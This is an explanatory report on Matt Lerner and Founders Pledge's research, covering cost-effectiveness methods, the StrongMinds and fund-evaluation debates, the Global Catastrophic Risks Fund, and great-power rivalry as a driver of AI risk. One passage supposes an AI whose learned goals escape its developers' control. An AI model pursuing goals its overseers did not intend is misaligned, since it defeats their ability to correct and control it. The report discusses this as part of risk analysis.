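# Matt Lerner and Founders Pledge's research on AI and catastrophic-risk giving

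## Who Matt Lerner is and how Founders Pledge directs money

Matt Lerner leads the research team at Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on where to give their money. The team looks for organisations that do an unusual amount of good per dollar. Its fields include global health, climate change and global catastrophic risks, such as nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or loss of control over advanced AI. Since mid-2026 Lerner has also headed the programme on catastrophic risks, which funds work on AI safety and governance as well as unofficial diplomacy between the United States, China and Russia.

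Lerner's formal title is Managing Director, Research. He is a quantitative social scientist by training. According to his Founders Pledge staff biography, *Matt Lerner*, he worked as a data scientist and journalist at the World Bank and The Economist before taking over the research team in July 2021. His earlier research was mostly in development economics. He worked on large surveys of entrepreneurs in developing countries and an open-source toolkit for measuring the returns to education, and wrote a graduate thesis on the effects of giving people cash. He also describes himself as a "so-called superforecaster", a label for people with outstanding records in predicting world events.

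### The pledge, the advice and the funds

In 2015, Founders Pledge grew out of Founders Forum, a European network of technology entrepreneurs. Members make a legally binding pledge to give away part of their personal proceeds, typically from the sale of a company. Open Philanthropy's *Founders Pledge — General Support (2018)* notes that each member picks the percentage. Joining is free. Members also choose which charities to support, so the research team has to persuade them to follow its recommendations.

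Money reaches the charities that the team favours in two main ways. In an advised grant, a donor gives on Founders Pledge's recommendation, usually through accounts and payment systems that Founders Pledge provides. In a pooled fund, many donors pay in and Founders Pledge's own managers decide where the money goes. Lerner has described this giving on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out, with evidence and argument, how to do the most good. He explained that most of the money moves through advice to members, that those grants are largely not public, and that members also support many charities of their own choosing. The published grant lists therefore cover only part of what Founders Pledge influences.

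By April 2025, according to Founders Pledge's *Our story*, more than 2,050 members had pledged over $11.5 billion and donated over $1.5 billion. Many of the pledges depend on companies that their founders have yet to sell. *Funding high-impact global change* (2026), which uses data from March 2026, reports that members have moved over $1.7 billion to charity since Founders Pledge began. *5 Moments of Progress We’re Proud Of*, from around the end of 2025, gives a higher total of over $2 billion, from more than 2,200 members. The $1.7 billion figure is safer to use because it comes with a date and a breakdown.

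By March 2026, members and the wider public had granted about $493 million to the research team's recommendations, a little under 30% of the $1.7 billion. In 2025, the recommendations received $196 million, compared with total grants of almost $298 million, or about two-thirds. These shares are approximate because the sums don't cover exactly the same donors, but the increase is too large for that to explain. A few very large gifts contributed to the increase, including $23 million in December 2025 for DEPLOY/US, which builds support for climate policy on the American right.

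Founders Pledge also reports that for every dollar donated to it in 2025, it helped to move $31.10 to charity and directed $16.90 to its recommendations. Founders Pledge's *Unlocking extraordinary impact* puts its operating expenses that year at $11.6 million before audit, and $196 million divided by $11.6 million is $16.90. The calculation counts every dollar that went to a recommended organisation, including money that donors would have given there anyway. The $31.10 figure is consistent with the $359 million that members contributed in 2025. Founders Pledge also reports that charities received $297 million in grants, and much of the difference is probably in donor-advised funds, accounts that let people set money aside for charity now and choose the recipients later.

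### Who pays the running costs

Since members pay no fees, donors cover the $11.6 million. Some donors are members, who paid for over 30% of operating expenses in 2024. Others belong to the Foundry, a group of entrepreneurs who each give $5,000 or more a year towards core costs. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder and a prominent funder of AI safety work, belongs to the Foundry and also advises Founders Pledge. Companies and foundations donate too.

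Open Philanthropy, a very large grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025, lists six grants to Founders Pledge worth about $11.3 million in total, and a further $4 million followed in April 2025. In *Global Catastrophic Risks Program*, Founders Pledge calls its independence "a strategic asset" because it can act where the largest funders are too slow, too constrained by politics or too closely associated with particular actors. Founders Pledge may well be independent in choosing individual grants, which its own staff select, but its overheads depend in part on Open Philanthropy, one of those largest funders.

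### Expected value and the GiveDirectly multiple

Lerner's team compares grants by estimating how much good each does per dollar, a method called cost-effectiveness analysis. Because many grants might fail, the team multiplies the size of each possible result by its probability and adds these up to get an expected value. It then compares the grant with GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to very poor households. A grant rated 1x is expected to do as much good as the same money given as cash.

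Suppose a $100,000 grant has a one in ten chance of doing as much good as $3 million in cash transfers, and otherwise does no good. Its expected value is $300,000 worth of cash transfers, three times the size of the grant, so it rates 3x. Founders Pledge is willing to make such grants, despite the 90% chance of achieving nothing, because it is risk-neutral, meaning it ranks options by expected value and applies no penalty for uncertainty as such.

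### The July 2025 statement of aims

In July 2025 Lerner posted *10 of Founders Pledge's biggest grants* on the EA Forum. He wrote the introduction, and Hannah Yang, the research team's communications lead, wrote the body, which had already appeared on the organisation's website. Lerner reposted it because he kept meeting the same three misconceptions: that Founders Pledge funds only climate work, that members' interests drive its choices, and that it moves little money.

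Of the ten grants on the list, four went to global health and development, three to catastrophic risks and three to climate. Climate received $12.5 million of the roughly $44 million, and catastrophic risks received about $7.4 million. Yang gives a total of over $323 million moved to recommended organisations in ten years.

It is harder to tell from a list of grants whether members' interests drive the choices. Lerner's denial is plausible as a description of the research, which starts from estimates of impact. But members' preferences have governed most of the money over the organisation's history, as the 30% share shows. They have also shaped the research. Lerner has explained that the team long sorted its recommendations into separate worldviews (broad moral outlooks, such as a focus on animals or on future generations) because donors move more readily between causes within one outlook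 than between outlooks.

According to the same introduction, Founders Pledge plans to "roughly triple" its giving to highly cost-effective opportunities, across all causes, over five years. Lerner did not name a base year, but tripling the 2025 figure of $196 million would mean giving close to $590 million a year by about 2030. He also wanted closer collaboration with the effective altruism community and more money for the pooled funds, which give staff more flexibility than advised grants do.

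### The Global Catastrophic Risks Fund

Founders Pledge opened its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund (the GCR Fund) in 2022. The organization already had pooled funds for global health and climate, and a Patient Philanthropy Fund that invests donations for use in the distant future. The GCR Fund spends in the present, and anyone can give to it. In the launch announcement, Founders Pledge linked the fund to its research team's recent work on conflict between great powers and on frontier military technology. The fund would focus especially on international stability, because Founders Pledge thought relations between states affect several of the largest risks at once. Founders Pledge appealed to two kinds of donor, arguing that some projects would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test for people alive now, while others mattered mainly for humanity's long-term future.

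The Fund makes grants that may not succeed but would have a very large impact if they did, which Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* calls "hits-based bets". The staff also consider whether a project would go ahead without the Fund's money, whether it could do harm, and whether a political opportunity is about to pass.

Christian Ruhl, a researcher with a background in international relations and the history of science, ran the Fund in its first years. It is unclear when he left. Open Philanthropy's page *Christian Ruhl* says he joined its biosecurity team in June 2025, but Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report* for the Fund calls him its co-lead "for 2025 & part of 2026". Both can be right only if he kept some role at the Fund after joining Open Philanthropy.

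Libbie Prescott came next. Founders Pledge announced her appointment in January 2026 in *Welcoming Dr. Libbie Prescott*. She holds a doctorate in molecular biology and had been a US diplomat, a Georgetown faculty member and a programme director at the US National Academies. Founders Pledge said it would continue its work on great-power competition, AI safety, biosecurity and nuclear risk, and look for new areas. Founders Pledge's *Libbie Prescott* still listed her as overseeing the Fund in May 2026, but by July the programme's page named Lerner as Program Lead, and Founders Pledge still listed him in that role in September. He works with Sammy Martin, a researcher who previously forecast AI risks, and Eli Sepulveda, a research assistant. Lerner had managed research on these subjects for years, but he is new to running the programme directly, and most of its record predates his leadership.

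The Fund's accounts show that it became a sizeable funder only recently. The figures for 2025 and for the whole period come from Founders Pledge, and the rest are calculated by subtraction.

| | Before 2025 | In 2025 | All time, to the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributed to the Fund | $2.7 million | $8.3 million | $10.9 million |
| Granted by the Fund | $1.9 million | $1.7 million | $3.6 million |

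The Fund received three-quarters of its lifetime contributions in a single year. It had granted about a third of the lifetime total and held about $7.5 million in December 2025. The balance was this large partly because strong contributions came in late in the year, and Founders Pledge expected to spend most of it over the following quarters. Founders Pledge pays the Fund's management costs, so donors' contributions go entirely to grants.

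Founders Pledge's *Reducing global catastrophic risks* gives a similar figure of $10.8 million, but this is the total that donors contributed to the whole programme in 2025, including the GCR Fund, the Patient Philanthropy Fund and direct gifts to recommended charities.

The Fund is also small compared with other giving connected to Founders Pledge. In 2023, members and other donors in the Founders Pledge community gave $30.3 million to charities working on global risks, including $9.2 million to recommended charities, according to Founders Pledge's *Global catastrophic risks*. Two advised grants, of $3 million in October 2023 and $2.5 million in January 2024, total more than the Fund had paid out by the end of 2025.

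Descriptions of the Fund's work sometimes count the two kinds of money together. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) credits the Fund with directing over $1 million to five AI projects, but according to its notes, $200,000 of that came from community donations. The Fund's own share was about $965,000.

### Who wrote what

Lerner has published little under his own name on the subjects his programme now covers. In March 2026 his EA Forum account, Matt_Lerner, listed six posts, none about conflict between great powers. They were the July 2025 post, a job advertisement for The Economist, a joint 2022 post on how charity evaluators measure good, a long 2020 review of whether lobbying works, a thread of short notes, and a link to a paper on carbon taxes. His comments come closer to that subject. In one exchange about nuclear war, he argued that the uncertainties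 are large enough to justify some attention to it as a possible cause of human extinction.

Lerner's colleagues wrote the main reports. Ruhl's research at Founders Pledge covered great-power conflict and weapons of mass destruction, according to his biography at the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and it led directly to some of the Fund's grants. Martin wrote the account of the 2026 AI grants. As head of research, Lerner is responsible for the team's output, but the arguments in it are not necessarily his own. His forum profile describes his comments there as his own opinions "unless otherwise noted", so they do not necessarily represent Founders Pledge.

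## How Lerner compares causes and grants under uncertainty

Lerner has explained most of his method in comments on the EA Forum, often while answering critics of a particular charity rating. The best-documented cases come from global health, where other researchers can check his estimates against trial data. These cases are also the best guide to how he is likely to judge grants on catastrophic risks, where nobody can run a trial.

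### Ranking causes within a worldview

Founders Pledge's three worldviews have been current generations, animal welfare and longtermism, which gives great weight to people who will live in the distant future. The team looks for the best options within each worldview, since a member who cares about rare diseases may well switch to malaria prevention but is much less likely to switch to chicken welfare. Lerner concedes that the team thereby avoids the question of how to rank causes across worldviews.

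The GiveDirectly multiple works for comparing a malaria charity with a deworming charity, since both help people alive today. But someone must decide how much a chicken's suffering counts against a person's poverty before putting a chicken charity on the same scale.

Even if Lerner is right about donors, leaving this open makes it harder to decide what to propose to them. Suppose an adviser has a 30% chance of persuading a donor to fund a malaria charity and a 3% chance of persuading the same donor to fund a chicken charity. The malaria charity is the better proposal unless the chicken charity does more than ten times as much good per dollar, and the team can't know whether it does without making the comparison it avoids.

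The separation has also affected what the team studies. When Lerner described the system, Founders Pledge had no dedicated animal welfare researcher and took its recommendations in that field from partner organisations. It had also moved less money to animal welfare than to other causes. Lerner said he wasn't sure whether the lack of a researcher explained the lower giving or the other way round, and called the question a good prompt to think harder about the subject.

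### Risk neutrality and the cost of research time

For choices within a worldview, Lerner contrasts Founders Pledge's risk-neutral approach with that of GiveWell, a charity evaluator known for long investigations of global health programmes. He recommends GiveWell's top charities to any donor who wants high confidence that a gift will work.

Risk neutrality also affects how long his staff spend on each grant. The Global Health and Development Fund, one of Founders Pledge's pooled funds, has often made grants of $50,000 to $200,000 to young organisations. Lerner argues that researchers should not investigate each one as thoroughly as GiveWell would, because they could use the time to find and assess other promising grants. Some applicants also need money urgently. If they close or fail to grow while researchers refine an estimate, donors lose the chance of a very large success. Founders Pledge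 therefore has guidelines on how long to spend on a grant, based on what else the researcher could achieve in that time.

In a made-up example, a researcher has 20 working days and can either review four $100,000 grants quickly or one thoroughly. The four quick grants average 9x, so together they do as much good as $3.6 million in cash transfers. The thorough review finds one grant worth 12x, which does as much good as $1.2 million in cash transfers. If the other $300,000 would have sat idle, the quick reviews do three times as much good. But if donors would have given that money to charities rated 10x, the thorough option comes to $4.2 million and does more good. Lerner's argument is therefore strongest when good opportunities are scarcer than money, or when donors would otherwise give to something much less effective.

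Lerner's staff produce a cost-effectiveness analysis for nearly every grant, but he calls its role in the health fund "indicative" rather than "determinative". He wants to avoid favouring charities just because their results are easy to measure. Other considerations can tilt a decision either way, and some of them also enter the analysis as subjective inputs, such as a researcher's estimate that a new technology will spread.

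### "Best" giving and "better" giving

Expected value can favour work that sounds unattractive. In one comment, Lerner imagined a popular programme that saves a life for every $1 million and a less popular one that saves a life for every $100,000. Both are far less cost-effective than GiveWell's top charities, which he estimates save a life for about $5,000. Yet moving $1 billion from the first programme to the second would save 10,000 lives instead of 1,000. Saving the additional 9,000 lives through top charities would cost $45 million, so it would be worth spending up to that much to move the money.

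The result depends on leverage, meaning the money moved per dollar spent moving it. In this example, the effort breaks even when each dollar spent moves about $22. More generally, Lerner says that improving donations by only 0.1x is worthwhile if each dollar of effort moves $100, because 100 times 0.1x is 10x. He thinks such opportunities are hard to find, but suggests looking at jobs with influence over large government or foundation budgets and at research that would clearly change how a big funder spends.

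Founders Pledge still declines to help donors give somewhat better within fields such as American education or the arts, a policy its staff broadly agreed on after many internal conversations. Lerner says that giving such help would be "value drift" and would reduce the organisation's impact over the medium and long term. That is a reasonable worry for an adviser whose main service is persuading people to change causes. However, he does not estimate this loss or compare it with the possible gain, so the policy rests on a judgement about the organisation rather than on an expected value calculation.

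### StrongMinds

The debate over StrongMinds, a charity that treats depression with group therapy, was a difficult public test of Lerner's method. Founders Pledge had recommended StrongMinds in a 2019 report. Because of that recommendation, Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income and advises them where to give, listed the charity as "top-rated". Around the start of 2023, a forum post, *StrongMinds should not be a top-rated charity yet*, argued that the evidence was too weak, that StrongMinds had made little effort to measure its own results, and that it had not done research it once promised.

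By then, Founders Pledge had a newer, unpublished analysis. Lerner's team had taken estimates from the Happier Lives Institute, a research group that compares charities by their effect on wellbeing, and converted them into a GiveDirectly multiple. Without subjective discounts for doubts about the evidence, the result was 5–6x. The bar for recommending a charity to members was 1x, while the health fund required 10x for its own grants.

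Lerner agreed that the reported effects of StrongMinds' therapy were very large. He rejected the possibility that the therapy did nothing and that fraud or wishful thinking had produced the results, because outside research supported the therapy and StrongMinds had been open with his team and willing to undergo a randomised trial. He thought it very likely that bias had inflated a real effect, for example because patients told interviewers what they thought the interviewers wanted to hear.

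He then worked out how much bias there could be without changing the recommendation. If bias accounted for 80% of the measured effect, a 6x rating would fall to 1.2x, only slightly above the 1x bar. A 5x rating would fall to exactly 1x, and any further bias would put the charity below the bar.

Lerner did not immediately withdraw the recommendation. He said the team would address the criticism at its next scheduled review, and he cut his probability that the new rating would fall between 5.5x and 7x from 80% to about 40%. He still put the chance of keeping the recommendation at 70–80%. In a later comment, he reported that the undiscounted figure was still 5–6x but that subjective discounts reduced it to 1–2x, which he said agreed with GiveWell's analysis.

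The episode supports part of his method. Lerner shared the calculations, named the main weakness, and made numerical predictions that others could later check. The recommendation held up after a large correction, as he had predicted it probably would. A charity can be worth recommending even when nobody knows its effect precisely, if the low estimates still meet the standard for a recommendation.

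But the first rating was roughly three to five times too high by the team's later estimate, and his original 80% forecast was badly overconfident if it referred to the discounted rating. The recommendation stood mainly because the bar was low, but donors choosing between charities needed a more accurate number. Lerner had said that GiveWell's top charities were around twice as cost-effective as StrongMinds, which implies about 10–12x. If StrongMinds is rated at 1–2x, those charities are at least five times as cost-effective, so a donor who picked StrongMinds over one of them gave up far more than the first rating suggested.

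### Giving What We Can's evaluation of the health fund

In 2024, Giving What We Can examined the Global Health and Development Fund to decide whether to recommend it alongside GiveWell. It spent about ten researcher-days on each evaluation that year, including planning and correspondence. Its staff read three of the fund's grant evaluations in full and checked whether the estimates supported the fund's claim that its grants were worth at least 10x. They chose relatively large grants, expecting these to show more careful work than usual.

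They found a serious problem in each case:

| Grant | Problem | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| An organisation that later applied for a second grant | One input had an extra zero | The estimate fell from 42x to 12x |
| A programme to reduce child deaths | The researcher applied an effect found in older children to the death rate for all children, although most deaths occur in the first months of life | The benefit was about 50% too high, and the corrected estimate fell below 10x |
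| A new technology | The researcher assumed a 35% chance of large-scale adoption without enough justification | A small reduction put the estimate below 10x |

For the new technology, Founders Pledge itself used a 25% chance about six months later and did not explain the change. Using 25% in the original calculation also brings the result below 10x.

Giving What We Can's *Our 2024 evaluations of evaluators* gives two main reasons for not recommending the fund. The fund's estimates did not reliably show that grants passed the 10x bar, and the senior researcher who managed it had just left. Giving What We Can was not confident that the quality of the work would stay as high, because Founders Pledge had too little internal peer review. Giving What We Can still thought the fund might be as good as GiveWell, and credited it with supporting several organisations before GiveWell did.

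### Lerner's reply

Lerner replied on 3 December 2024, six days after Whitfield and Hoeijmakers (2024), in *GWWC's 2024 evaluations of evaluators*, announced the results on the EA Forum. He called the evaluation thorough and said he understood the decision. But he doubted that any organisation except GiveWell could have passed. He thought Giving What We Can had implicitly answered yes to three questions to which Founders Pledge answers no:

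- Must someone spend a lot of time on a precise estimate before calling a grant cost-effective?
- Should the cost-effectiveness analysis alone decide whether to make a grant?
- Is maximising the calculated value of every single grant the best way to make a whole programme cost-effective?

Aidan Whitfield of Giving What We Can answered the next day that his team would also say no to all three. He accepted rough estimates, as long as they used conservative assumptions and still came out above 10x. He objected that the three he had checked did not clearly do so. He also accepted that some grants would fail, which was why the team had looked at more than one.

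Lerner's first question therefore doesn't address much of the criticism. Limited time can explain why a researcher did not investigate the chance of adoption more deeply, but it is a weaker excuse for an extra zero or a mismatched death rate, which a colleague might have caught in a short review. Lerner agreed that Founders Pledge should reduce its error rate, but argued that mistakes alone don't prove a lack of rigour. He is right that a good process can produce some errors. Still, the evaluators found problems in all three estimates they checked, which is a bad sign even though the sample is small.

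The disagreement over his second question is partly about how the fund used its numbers. Whitfield said the fund made grants only when the estimate exceeded 10x, and that he knew of no grant above that level that had been ineligible. Under that rule, a low estimate can stop a grant by itself, even if other considerations also affect the final choice. But Lerner pointed out that staff put their wider judgement into the inputs. If a 35% chance of success partly reflects a researcher's enthusiasm for a project, the resulting multiple isn't an independent check on that enthusiasm.

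His third question is whether errors even out over many grants. A risk-neutral funder can tolerate errors that are as often too low as too high. But a funder who picks the highest estimates will tend to pick ones that are too high, a problem known as the optimizer's curse. A commenter in the same discussion imagined 100 grants that are all worth almost exactly 10 units. A hurried evaluator estimates their value with random errors that have a standard deviation of 3 units, then funds the top 16. Those grants will have estimates of about 13 or more, with an average of about 14.6, although each is worth only about 10.

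Another commenter, Karthik Tadepalli, replied that the problem is smaller when grants differ greatly in their true value, and that evaluators can guard against it by choosing cautious inputs. Whitfield's objection was that the fund's inputs were not cautious enough. All three problems his team found made the grants look better than the evidence justified.

Lerner's best evidence is the fund's record. He pointed out that GiveWell and other donors had later supported a good number of its grantees after doing their own analysis. Rosie Bettle, who had managed the fund before moving to GiveWell, took responsibility for most of the errors and said she might have spent too little time on the evaluations. But she thought results should count for more than spot checks of early estimates. She did not yet regard any grants as failures, although many were too recent to judge. Whitfield replied that several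 successes came from one charity incubator with a limited supply of new organisations, and that a different researcher would be choosing future grants.

Bettle and Whitfield were also thinking of different donors. Bettle had focused on people who would not otherwise have given to GiveWell, so a grant worth 8x could still be a large improvement. Giving What We Can wanted to advise donors who could give to GiveWell instead, and for them an uncertain 10x was not enough reason to switch.

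Founders Pledge has since renamed the fund the Global Health and Development Catalytic Impact Fund. According to Giving What We Can's page on the fund, it remains risk-neutral and now aims for 15x or more on average. A higher target leaves more room for error, since the true value is still 10x if an estimate of 15x is 50% too high. Giving What We Can hosts the fund on its donation platform but still doesn't rely on it for recommendations.

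### Applying the method to catastrophic risks

Risk neutrality matters even more in catastrophic-risk work, where a project may have a small chance of preventing an enormous loss. A funder who demanded strong evidence of success would reject almost everything. Lerner's case for quick decisions also applies to small grants with short political deadlines, but it is weaker for large ones. Founders Pledge has advised on grants of $2.5 million and $3 million in this field, and a few more weeks of research cost little compared with those sums.

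Correcting mistakes is the hardest part of Lerner's approach to apply to catastrophic risks. With StrongMinds, he could compare the estimate with outside studies and GiveWell's analysis, and a trial was on the way. Other evaluators later endorsed some of the health fund's grantees. Such checks are scarce for catastrophic risks, according to Townsend (2023) in *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund*, an evaluation for Giving What We Can of a fund run by Longview Philanthropy, another adviser to donors. He noted that much of the work is new, that funders have no agreed measures of success and that direct feedback on results is hard to find. Experts often disagree about whether a grant does good or harm.

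A grant on AI or nuclear policy could make things worse, whereas Lerner's discount for bias in the StrongMinds data could only shrink the benefit towards zero, however large the bias. The 3x grant in the earlier example had a one in ten chance of doing $3 million worth of good. Adding a one in twenty chance of equal harm halves its expected value to 1.5x. If the two chances were equal, the expected value would be zero. A risk-neutral funder still has to estimate these probabilities. Lerner has shown some interest in more formal ways of doing so. He once asked on the forum whether anyone had applied fault tree analysis, an engineering method that breaks a disaster down into the events that could cause it, to extinction risk from AI.

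The optimizer's curse may also be worse for catastrophic-risk grants. As Tadepalli's reply implies, the curse matters less when the true differences between grants are larger than the errors in estimating them. Here the differences could be huge, but so could the errors, and a funder without feedback has little way to tell which is larger.

Commenting on nuclear war, Lerner objected to another forum user's claim that humanity's long-term future would probably be fine if 1,000 to 10,000 people survived a catastrophe. He said people often assume this instead of defending it. A loss of 99.9999% of today's population would leave roughly 8,000 people. For most species, he argued, a population that small would face a significant risk of extinction, and there is very little evidence on whether human survivors could recover. He therefore thought near-extinction events deserved attention even from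 people who care mainly about the distant future.

Lerner wrote that it would be absurd to treat bad zoning laws as an extinction risk just because nobody can prove that they aren't one. Nuclear war is different, he argued, because it is among the very few things that could kill a very large share of humanity. He conceded that his argument did not show how nuclear war ranks against other extinction risks, and that there were strong arguments for ranking it lower. Even if it does rank lower, he added, some nuclear grants could be highly cost-effective, because funders choose between particular projects, not whole causes.

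This is a good reason to investigate nuclear war, but an expected value estimate also needs the probability that survivors of a near-extinction event would never recover. Lerner's argument rules out treating that probability as zero but gives little basis for choosing between 1% and 10%. For a donor concerned mainly with future generations, preventing such an event is worth roughly ten times as much at 10% as at 1%.

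An outside review could check the GCR Fund's reasoning even if nobody can yet measure its results, but no such review appears to have been published. In 2023, Townsend wrote that Giving What We Can aimed to evaluate the fund the following year, but the fund wasn't among the three evaluations in 2024. Giving What We Can's *Our 2025 evaluations of evaluators* covers only global health and wellbeing. In *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators*, the organisation lists Longview's fund and EA Funds' Long-Term Future Fund among its next priorities for catastrophic risks.

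Giving What We Can used to recommend the GCR Fund because Founders Pledge managed it. It dropped that recommendation when it limited its list to organisations backed by evaluators it had examined, according to its *Founders Pledge* page for the fund as of July 2026. Giving What We Can had never assessed the fund's grants, so the change was not a judgement on them.

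## Rivalry between great powers as a driver of AI risk

Founders Pledge's work on catastrophic risks starts from the claim that competition between the most powerful states makes the worst outcomes of new technology more likely. The published case for this claim comes mainly from the researchers Christian Ruhl and Stephen Clare.

### How the claim grew

Clare's *Great power conflict report* for Founders Pledge treats conflict between great powers as a "risk factor", something that raises the chance of many different disasters. He estimated about a one in three chance of a war on the scale of the Second World War or larger over the next 100 years.

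Clare combined three models to reach that figure, weighting them by how much he believed each one. The first assumes that major wars continue at their modern rate of about two per century. The second assumes that a war of some size starts every two years, and that a few wars are thousands of times deadlier than the average. The third assumes that the risk fell considerably after 1945. Under the first model, if major wars start at random, the chance of at least one in 100 years is 1 − e⁻², or about 86%. The overall figure of one in three therefore depends heavily on the more peaceful third model.

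Clare then traced five routes from rivalry to a catastrophe that could end or permanently cripple civilisation: a failure to cooperate against some other threat, a technological disaster, nuclear war, permanent totalitarian rule, and a war that leaves humanity too weak to survive a later disaster. He found that most of the risk came from failed cooperation and from emerging technologies such as advanced AI, which could cause a catastrophe without a war. However, he supplied the probability of each step himself, so the ranking mostly reflects his own judgement. In *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*, published on the EA Forum, Clare (2022) similarly distinguished between the harm from international tension and the harm from war.

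Between 2022 and 2024, Founders Pledge and the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, jointly published a second report that narrowed the subject to technology. According to Founders Pledge's *Great power competition and transformative technologies report*, competition between the strongest states is "likely one of the biggest drivers of existential risk". By 2026, Founders Pledge had gone further and called cooperation between great powers "a precondition for successfully navigating transformative technology".

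### Does rivalry make AI more dangerous?

The argument begins with the premise that rivalry speeds up dangerous technology. Founders Pledge's *How philanthropists can help slow the race to dangerous AI*, from late 2024, gives two Cold War examples. In the 1950s, American experts believed the Soviet Union had built a stockpile of intercontinental missiles, and the United States rushed to catch up. The Soviets had only four, while the United States had about forty. Later, the Soviet Union kept expanding its biological weapons programme because officials thought President Nixon's renunciation of such weapons was a trick. The second example relies on defectors' testimony, chiefly that of Ken Alibek, a former leader of the programme.

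In both cases, a government raced against an exaggerated or imaginary threat. The same could happen with AI even if both governments are cautious. A country that suspects its rival is about to deploy an unsafe system may cut its own safety testing to avoid falling behind, and the rival may then do the same.

But companies also race each other, as the article acknowledges, so AI could advance dangerously fast even if Washington and Beijing were on good terms. Rivalry also doesn't always lead states to take risks. The paper *Safety Not Guaranteed* uses a formal model of technology races to examine when states deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. In the model, if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state holds back from the risky technology unless it catches up. If the model is right, reducing hostility could make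 AI safer even while the competition continues.

Experts also disagree about whether faster development is bad. In RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from an initiative that Founders Pledge has supported, Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could help stability, while Miles Brundage argues that racing risks disaster. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual case for racing is self-defeating. If superintelligent AI would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a rival that wants to survive has a strong reason to start a conflict before the leader builds it. The paper argues that racing also makes it more likely that someone loses control of the AI.

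The joint report examines seven harmful effects of rivalry and sorts them into three groups: a higher risk of war, a higher risk of accidents, and the spread of dangerous technologies. With AI, for example, a military might let software advise on nuclear decisions, a developer might skip tests, or a tool for designing biological agents might reach terrorists.

Founders Pledge says it has "a lot of uncertainty" about the size of these effects and, in some cases, about whether they are harmful at all. It concludes only that more intense competition probably raises the risk through most of them. The effect on the spread of technology, for example, can be unclear because a government that sees AI as a military asset may push its companies to build it faster but may also guard the finished system more closely than they would.

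The case for philanthropy also requires that few others fund this work. Founders Pledge estimates that unofficial dialogues involving the United States receive only $1 million to $4 million a year from philanthropy. The bottom of that range looks too low for 2025, when the GCR Fund alone granted about $930,000 for diplomatic work. Even $4 million is very little for a subject of this importance. But think tanks, governments and many foundations already spend heavily on national competitiveness, so only work on the overlap between great-power rivalry and extreme risks is neglected. Scarce funding also doesn't prove that more money would help.

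Tractability is the weakest part of the argument, and Founders Pledge calls it its "biggest concern". States have strong reasons to compete, and people inside them, such as politicians who want to look tough, benefit from encouraging competition. Founders Pledge replies that donors can still make progress on narrower problems by funding research on safety culture in government agencies, better assessments of foreign threats, or efforts to stop dangerous technologies from spreading. Because governments spend so much on defence, a small improvement in their decisions could be worth far more than the grant. Such grants are a reasonable bet for a risk-neutral funder, but this reply doesn't show that donors can reduce the rivalry itself.

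### Is cooperation a precondition?

"Precondition" is a stronger claim than Clare's "risk factor". A company with a ten-year lead over every rival, foreign or domestic, could still lose control of its AI because its engineers misunderstood the goals their AI had learned. Great-power rivalry would not have caused that disaster, and a treaty between the United States and China would not have corrected the engineers' mistake.

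If the same company uses the ten years to solve the technical problem, humanity gets through the transition safely without any agreement between great powers. Cooperation is therefore neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for a safe transition.

Founders Pledge could answer that no developer is likely to have such a lead. If several states can build dangerous AI, one state's caution doesn't protect it from another's accident, so cooperation becomes much more important. That defence is plausible, but it shows that cooperation is very useful in the most likely situations, not that it is a precondition in all of them. The difference affects where donors should give. Technical safety research would be of little use without cooperation if cooperation were a precondition, but if it is one of several things that reduce the risk, donors have to compare diplomatic and technical grants on their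 merits.

### How a Track II dialogue could slow a race

Founders Pledge prefers to reduce rivalry through Track II dialogues, which are unofficial meetings of experts and former officials from rival states. Practitioners often call these meetings Track 1.5 when some serving officials take part. Ruhl explains the reasoning in Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*, from around mid-2024, and thanks Lerner, among others, for comments on the draft.

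Ruhl starts with the security dilemma, in which a state that feels insecure builds up its defences. Its rival can't tell whether the build-up is defensive, so it builds up too, and the first state takes this as proof it was right to worry. Both end up less safe, although neither wanted a fight. AI makes the problem worse because satellites can photograph missile silos but can't inspect software, and because the same methods can make a system both safer and more useful.

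A dialogue could interrupt this process. Experts from both sides meet, often in a third country, to discuss what their governments fear and intend, then brief officials at home. Intelligence analysts compare the experts' accounts with other evidence, such as purchases of computer chips. If the evidence fits, each government can rule out some of its worst fears, which weakens the case for racing. A dialogue fails if nobody with influence hears the briefing, so Ruhl advises against funding dialogues with no connection to policymakers.

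He gives an example of how the contacts could help in a crisis. State A's intelligence agencies notice that state B has gathered enormous computing power and seems about to train a transformative AI system. Participants from A contact leading AI scientists in B, whom they know from earlier meetings. If those scientists think the training run may be unsafe, A can raise the alarm internationally, ask for proof of safety, and press B to pause.

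How much A learns depends on whether the scientists are well informed and free to speak. Suppose A first thinks there is a 50% chance that the run is dangerous. Scientists in B would call a safe run safe 90% of the time, but they would call a dangerous run safe 60% of the time, because some would know nothing about it and others would be afraid to speak. By Bayes' rule, their reassurance should lower A's estimate only to 40%, while a warning should raise it to 80%. Such contacts may therefore be better at confirming danger than at calming fears. However, a scientist who gave a warning could face serious trouble at home, and A might respond by speeding up its own programme.

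Ruhl writes that dialogues also let outside experts work on technical problems that officials lack the time or knowledge to solve, which he calls a "diplomatic subsidy". They can also test ideas before governments commit to them, keep talks going after an election, and build up a group of specialists whom governments can later hire. He thinks the strongest case for dialogues is that they can bring a neglected danger to the attention of several governments at once, including China's, which foreign donors have few other ways to influence. A session usually costs $100,000 to $300,000.

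### Evidence from past dialogues

The best-known example is the Pugwash Conferences, which have brought together scientists from rival states since 1957. During talks on a nuclear test ban, American negotiators wanted inspectors to check whether tremors in the Soviet Union were earthquakes or secret tests, and the Soviets objected. Pugwash participants proposed sealed "black box" earthquake detectors instead. The proposal helped restart the talks, and two senior American officials, including President Kennedy's science adviser, credited it with a breakthrough. The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty did not use the detectors.

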